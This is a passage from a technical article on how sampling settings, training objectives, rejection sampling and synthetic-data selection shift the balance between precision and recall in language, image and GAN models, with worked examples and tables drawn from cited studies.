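The last column uses an exchange rate of ½, so it counts a shortfall only where the model gives a word less than half its true probability. Maximum recall would be 1 at every temperature in the table, because changing the temperature doesn't change the support. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) point out this limitation of support-based scores in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*.

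Lowering the temperature to 0.5 almost eliminates the nonsense words, but it also cuts the probability of "piano" to a tenth of its former value. Raising it to 1.2 makes "piano" slightly more likely and more than doubles the probability of nonsense. At a temperature of 2, the 100 nonsense words take up so much probability that even "drawer" becomes too rare, and recall falls below its starting value.

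Nucleus sampling does better here. A threshold of 0.9 removes all the nonsense and none of the good words, while a threshold of 0.8 removes "piano" too. But the example favors truncation, because every good word is more probable than every bad one. If the model had given "piano" the same 0.001 as each nonsense word, no threshold could have separated them. The best threshold also varies within a text. After "Her name was", a threshold of 0.9 would remove a tenth of the model's probability even if every candidate were a real name.

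Other methods adapt the cut-off to the context. *GUARD* (Ding, Garces Arias and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. Typical sampling keeps tokens whose negative log-probability is close to the entropy of the model's prediction. Min-p sampling keeps tokens that have at least a set fraction of the top token's probability, so the cut-off rises with the model's confidence. With a fraction of 0.05, the cut-off in the example is 0.025, which keeps "piano" and drops the nonsense.

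In practice, the choice among truncation methods may matter little. *RANKGEN* (Krishna, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested four older language models on Wikipedia and on books. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average MAUVE score was 77.3 for nucleus sampling, 77.4 for top-K and 77.1 for typical sampling. Sampling without truncation averaged 74.8, although on books it beat nucleus sampling for both sizes of GPT-2, unlike in the earlier tests on web text. Generating several samples and keeping one can help or harm, depending on how the sample is selected. Keeping the one with the lowest perplexity out of 20 nucleus samples reduced the average from 77.3 to 65.2, while using a separate network trained to recognise the true continuation of a passage to choose among the 20 raised it to 83.4.

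### Why heating a model can lower recall

Verine and colleagues (2025) prove a general limit on what temperature can do. For texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens,

precision(t) ≤ (number of texts P can produce / V^L) × e^(ZL/τ)

Z is the largest gap between the scores the network gives two tokens before it converts the scores to probabilities. The limit for recall is the same expression divided by t. As the temperature rises, the exponential approaches 1, leaving only the share of all possible token sequences that people might write. That share is tiny for texts of any length.

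To estimate how few tokens are acceptable at each step, Verine and colleagues counted how many it took to cover 90% of a strong model's probability. It took 0.03% of the vocabulary for programming problems and 3.86% for stories. Covering 99% took 8.08% and 24.9%, respectively.

They also analysed a simplified model with one error of each kind. It gives some good tokens too little probability at one position in the text, and gives bad tokens a little probability at another. Raising the temperature corrects the first error and worsens the second, so recall can rise at first but must eventually fall. To check this, they trained a model to write multiplications of two-digit numbers modulo 97, and made some digits too rare in its training data. Recall rose with temperature, then dropped to zero.

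### Guidance and truncation for images

The corresponding control for a diffusion model is guidance strength, w. At each step from noise to image, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. The sampler starts from the prediction without the prompt and moves w times the difference between the two. With w = 1, it uses the prediction with the prompt, and with a larger w it overshoots. Roughly, this multiplies the probability of each image by

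(probability that the prompt fits the image)^(w − 1)

Suppose that for the prompt "bird", 60% of a model's images are typical birds, 30% are birds half hidden in a tree and 10% are broken, and that the probabilities that the prompt fits these images are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.1 respectively. With w = 2, the broken images fall to about 1.5% and the half-hidden birds to 20%. With w = 4, the broken images almost disappear, but the half-hidden birds fall to 6%. The sampler follows this multiplication only approximately, both in the noisy intermediate images and in the finished ones.

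GANs have a similar control, called hard truncation. A GAN turns random numbers into images, and hard truncation limits how far those numbers can be from zero. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023) measured both costs under hard truncation in *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows*. The table shows precision and recall, in percent, for BigGAN on CIFAR-10, two face datasets (CelebA and FFHQ) and ImageNet.

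| Limit on the inputs | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | FFHQ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 / 65.7 | 78.4 / 51.4 | 65.6 / 10.2 | 28.0 / 41.2 |
| 2.0 | 86.8 / 63.6 | 80.8 / 48.2 | 68.8 / 8.7 | 25.8 / 39.9 |
| 1.0 | 88.0 / 53.6 | 84.3 / 37.5 | 76.4 / 4.8 | 21.9 / 35.4 |
| 0.5 | 87.9 / 45.0 | 83.7 / 28.8 | 81.0 / 4.8 | 21.1 / 29.6 |

On the first three datasets, truncation mostly raised precision and lowered recall, but the amount of recall lost for each point of precision varied widely. On CIFAR-10, the tightest limit raised precision by 1.4 points and lowered recall by 20.7. On ImageNet, both scores fell at every step.

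### What different training objectives penalise

Training by maximum likelihood minimises KL(P‖Q), so it mainly penalises omissions. Verine and colleagues (2023) make the balance exact by proving that every f-divergence is a weighted sum of the losses along the precision-recall curve. Rearranging their result for the two directions of KL gives

KL(P‖Q) = ∫₀¹ (1 − recall(t)) / t dt + ∫₁^∞ (1 − precision(t)) / t² dt

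KL(Q‖P) = ∫₀¹ (1 − recall(t)) dt + ∫₁^∞ (1 − precision(t)) / t dt

In the first formula, the weight on lost recall grows without limit as t approaches 0, where only omitted mass counts. In the second formula, the weights on lost precision add up to infinity, so any invented mass makes the divergence infinite. For pure omission, it gives 0.5 from lost recall and 0.19 from lost precision, the same split we found earlier for KL(Q‖P).

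Verine and colleagues (2023) conclude that KL(Q‖P) still favours recall, because the weight in their version is 1/t for every t. But that version also multiplies each loss of recall by t, which cancels the extra weight.

The original form of adversarial training, the method behind GANs, minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence if the second network, called the discriminator, is perfect. That divergence is symmetric, so it penalises pure omission and pure invention equally. If the model is too simple to match P, the best fit may still have more of one error than the other. In a 2024 experiment, Verine, Pydi and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a target with two peaks, and the best fit under this divergence covered only one.

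### Training for a chosen point on the curve

A developer who knows which cost matters more could train a model to maximise precision(t), choosing t above 1 to target the type I cost or below 1 to target the type II cost.

Verine and colleagues (2023) train the discriminator on a divergence such as Pearson χ², because the gradients tend to vanish when it is trained directly for this objective, and the generator then learns almost nothing. The discriminator's output gives an estimate of the ratio P/Q for each generated image. They insert that estimate into the formula for precision(t) and adjust the generator to increase the result. They also prove that a small error in the discriminator's divergence leads to only a small error in the estimated objective.

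The next table shows their results for BigGAN on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.5 | 65.7 | 13.4 |
| t = 0.1 | 81.8 | 74.6 | 11.6 |
| t = 1 | 83.0 | 69.4 | 14.0 |
| t = 5 | 83.4 | 56.9 | 32.5 |
| t = 10 | 84.1 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| t = 20 | 90.0 | 21.8 | 67.0 |

Recall changes a lot with t, but precision hardly changes until t = 20, where precision is 3.5 points higher than with standard training and recall is 44 points lower. The models trained for high t lost parts of the real data early in training and never recovered them. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, raising t made the images clearer, but the model then generated mainly the digits 0, 1, 6, 7 and 9.

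The method worked better on FFHQ faces, where the researchers applied it to a BigGAN they had already trained. Training for t = 5 raised precision from 65.6 to 84.3 and reduced recall only from 10.2 to 8.5. Halving the spread of the random inputs gave almost the same precision, 84.5, but reduced recall to 1.6.

### Discarding samples after training

Rejection sampling changes a model's output without changing the model. It accepts each sample x with probability a(x) and discards the rest. If we knew P and Q, we could make a(x) proportional to P(x)/Q(x), and the accepted samples would follow P exactly wherever Q has mass. But this may take a huge number of tries for each accepted sample.

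Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, found the best rule for a fixed budget of K attempts per accepted sample:

a(x) = min( c × P(x)/Q(x), 1 )

where c is set so that the model's samples pass with an average probability of 1/K. The same rule is optimal for every f-divergence, so the user doesn't have to decide which cost to favour.

In the five-outcome example, P = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.2). With K = 1.25, the rule discards only the samples of outcome 5, all of them, which leaves (0.625, 0.375, 0, 0, 0). With K = 1.43, it also discards a fifth of the samples of outcome 1, which leaves outcomes 1 and 2 in their true proportions of 4 to 3. The original model had a precision and recall of 0.7 at t = 1. With the second correction, the model reaches a precision of 1 at a recall of 0.7.

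This agrees with the same paper's theorem that the rule multiplies precision at each level of recall by K, up to a maximum of 1. The maximum recall stays at 0.7 because discarding cannot create outcomes 3 and 4.

Rejection can restore outcomes that are rare but not impossible under Q, but it takes more attempts per accepted sample. Accepting one sample in K can make an outcome at most K times as probable as before. Raising an outcome's probability from 0.001 under Q to its value of 0.2 under P therefore takes about 200 attempts per accepted sample. The earlier model that emits 99% noise needs about 100, and its accepted samples could then match P exactly.

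These guarantees assume that we know P/Q, but in practice a discriminator has to estimate it. Verine and colleagues (2024) tested rejection sampling under this condition. On a grid of 25 two-dimensional Gaussians, accepting about 40% of a GAN's samples raised precision from 55.8% to 92.5%, while recall stayed at 100%. An older rejection method reached 89.9% precision at a similar acceptance rate. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, discarding three out of four samples improved FID from 1.97 to 1.57 but barely changed precision (77.9% to 78.5%) or recall (86.6% to 86.7%).

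Rejection reduces only one of the costs, so it makes sense to train the generator to reduce the other. The researchers trained BigGAN to minimise the divergence between P and the accepted samples, with a budget of two attempts per sample. Compared with a conventionally trained BigGAN using the same rejection rule, recall on CelebA rose from 57.8 to 65.2 and precision fell from 80.2 to 74.4. On ImageNet, recall rose from 34.3 to 46.2 and precision fell by only 0.9 points.

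### Instruction tuning and variety

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text to produce a base model, then tune it to follow instructions, often with human feedback. In *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) measured how this tuning changed the two costs in 2023 models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They gave each model the first ten words of web texts, collected 4,000 continuations and compared them with the originals, using GPT-2 embeddings and nearest-neighbour balls with k = 4.

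The tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than their base versions, while larger models had higher recall. In a second task, the models wrote Wikipedia-style biographies after seeing varying numbers of examples. More examples raised the precision of both the tuned and base models. They also raised the tuned models' recall considerably before it levelled off, still below that of the base models. Users could therefore recover some of the lost variety by giving the tuned models examples.

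Le Bronnec and colleagues also compared models with one another on 50 creative writing prompts. Against Llama 2 70B Chat as the reference, the tuned Mistral 7B had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83, so its texts lay almost entirely within the larger model's range but didn't cover all of it. Because the comparison had no human reference, it doesn't measure how much of human writing either model covered.

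*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* confirms that tuning on human preferences, especially by reinforcement learning, reduces the variety of words and sentence structures. But its main measure is the variety of meaning among outputs that meet a quality threshold, and it finds no such reduction there. The two results are compatible. Suppose a base model gives 10 acceptable answers in 100 attempts, all different, and a tuned model gives 90, half of them repeats. The tuned model is more repetitive but still gives 45 different acceptable answers, compared with the base model's 10.

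### The direction of KL in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, such as a score that predicts people's preferences. Developers often subtract a penalty, β KL(Q‖S), to keep the new model Q close to the starting model S. The best possible Q is then

Q(x) ∝ S(x) e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward for answer x. Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from Q to this target, with Q as the first argument. That is the mode-seeking direction, so a model that can't match the target may settle on a few of the best answers.

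Even a perfectly flexible model can lose variety, because the target is narrow when β is small. Suppose S gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0.5, and β = 0.1. The target makes the higher-reward answer e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the other, whose probability falls to 0.7%. If the rewards were equal, both answers would stay at 50%. At the optimum, then, variety is lost only among answers whose rewards differ.

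Reversing the penalty to β KL(S‖Q) changes the result. The best model is now

Q(x) = β S(x) / (ν − r(x))

where ν is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With the same numbers, the second answer keeps 9%. This penalty becomes infinite if Q drops anything that S can produce, so it protects coverage more strongly. But it protects the coverage of S, including any nonsense that S produces. Direction is also only part of the explanation, since raising β to about 0.22 in the usual penalty would leave the second answer with the same 9%.

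### Losses that restore recall

People often raise the temperature when a model's output is repetitive. Verine and colleagues (2025) tested this on difficult programming problems, using language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1 family. They approximated precision by pass@1, the share of attempts that solve the problem, and recall by the difference between pass@100 and pass@1. As the temperature rose, recall showed little or no gain before it fell, and the same happened with stories. Lowering the temperature usually raised precision and lowered recall. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from running its programs, whose precision didn't respond to temperature.

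The researchers therefore propose training for recall first and cooling the model afterwards if necessary. Their losses give each token in the training text a different weight. One of them, c-Div, multiplies the usual loss for a token by Q(x)^(1−α), where Q(x) is the model's current probability for it:

| α | Weight if Q(x) = 0.5 | Weight if Q(x) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 1 (maximum likelihood) | 1 | 1 |
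| 1.4 | 1.32 | 6.31 |

With α = 0.5, which is equivalent to an older method called GOLD, training focuses on tokens the model already predicts well, while α = 1.4 shifts the focus to those it predicts poorly. Another of the new losses, λ-PR, targets a chosen point on the precision-recall curve with t below 1.

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a small language model, to write stories from prompts. The scores use the method of Le Bronnec and colleagues.

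| Loss | Precision | Recall | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 81.4 | 8.9 | 0.104 |
| GOLD | 99.3 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| c-Div, α = 1.4 | 54.2 | 11.9 | 0.068 |
| λ-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 | 0.096 |

λ-PR raised recall by about 40% with almost no loss of precision. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it more than doubled recall, from 8.1 to 19.0, but precision fell from 77.4 to 59.9. MAUVE was best for maximum likelihood, so the overall match to human stories did not improve by that measure.

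The programming results are less convincing, because recall is measured as pass@100 minus pass@1, so it can rise when the model gets worse at single attempts. On simple Python problems, OLMo-1B had a precision of 42.0 and a recall of 36.6 with maximum likelihood, and a precision of 30.1 and a recall of 46.1 with c-Div. Adding precision and recall gives a pass@100 of 78.6 with maximum likelihood and 76.2 with c-Div, so the model with higher recall solved slightly fewer problems in 100 attempts. For a larger Llama model, pass@100 rose from 47.8 to 51.6, which is a real gain. Verine and colleagues add that the new losses can be less stable than maximum likelihood.

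### Repeated training on selected synthetic data

Generated text and images now end up in the training data of later models. If each model learns mainly from the output of the one before, rare outcomes can disappear over successive rounds, which researchers call model collapse. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied whether filtering the synthetic data prevents this.

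In theory, a Gaussian model's variance eventually shrinks to zero if each round replaces the training data with n samples from the latest model. Adding each round's samples to all the earlier data prevents this collapse. The expected variance then settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its original value, or about 99% for n = 200.

Selection can undo that protection. Qiao and colleagues prove that if each round adds only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance again goes to zero, even though the old data remains. For example, the quarter of a one-dimensional Gaussian's samples nearest its centre have only about 3% of the original variance. Every selected sample is typical of the real data and so adds little to the type I cost, but the rest of the distribution makes up a shrinking share of the growing pool. The variance in this case falls almost in proportion to one over the number of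 rounds, by the theorem on the rate of collapse.

The experiments used an image diffusion model and ten parties, such as hospitals that can't share records, each with a small, unrepresentative set of real images. In each round, the model generated 200,000 images, a selector added 50,000 of them to a pool, and the next model trained on a random sample of that pool. The table gives precision and recall after ten rounds.

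| Selection | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.51 / 0.28 |
| Nearest the centre of the local data | 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.46 |
| Matching the local covariance | 0.51 / 0.47 | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.51 |
| Combined scores from all parties | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing images near the centre of the local data was worse than choosing at random on both scores, especially recall. On the other two datasets, the same selector improved both scores. Qiao and colleagues attribute the CelebA result to the regular structure of faces, since even a biased set contains the features that all faces share. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the two local selectors had better recall than random choice but worse FID, so whether they did harm depends on the measure.

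In the researchers' own method, shown in the last row, the parties exchange artificial intermediate datasets instead of their real images and use them to score every candidate against each party's data. This method had the best recall on all three datasets. When the local sets were representative, ordinary selectors also improved FID compared with random choice. How well selection works therefore depends on how much of P the selector's reference data covers.

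### Which cost matters for which use

Verine and colleagues (2023) list high-resolution images and video, artistic work and three-dimensional design as uses that need precision, and data augmentation, drug discovery and anomaly detection as uses that need recall. Their 2025 paper adds program code to the uses that need precision, because code has to run, and open-ended creative writing to those that need recall. Art and creative writing may differ because a customer may want one good picture, while a writer looking for inspiration wants many different ideas.

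A synthetic training set needs variety, as the GSM8K experiment suggested when test accuracy rose with the diversity score. Bad examples are easier to deal with than missing ones if the developer can recognise them. Similarly, a programmer who runs tests on 100 candidate solutions and keeps one that passes can deal with bad candidates more easily than missing ones. For someone who asks for a single answer and can't check it, a low type I cost is usually worth some loss of variety.
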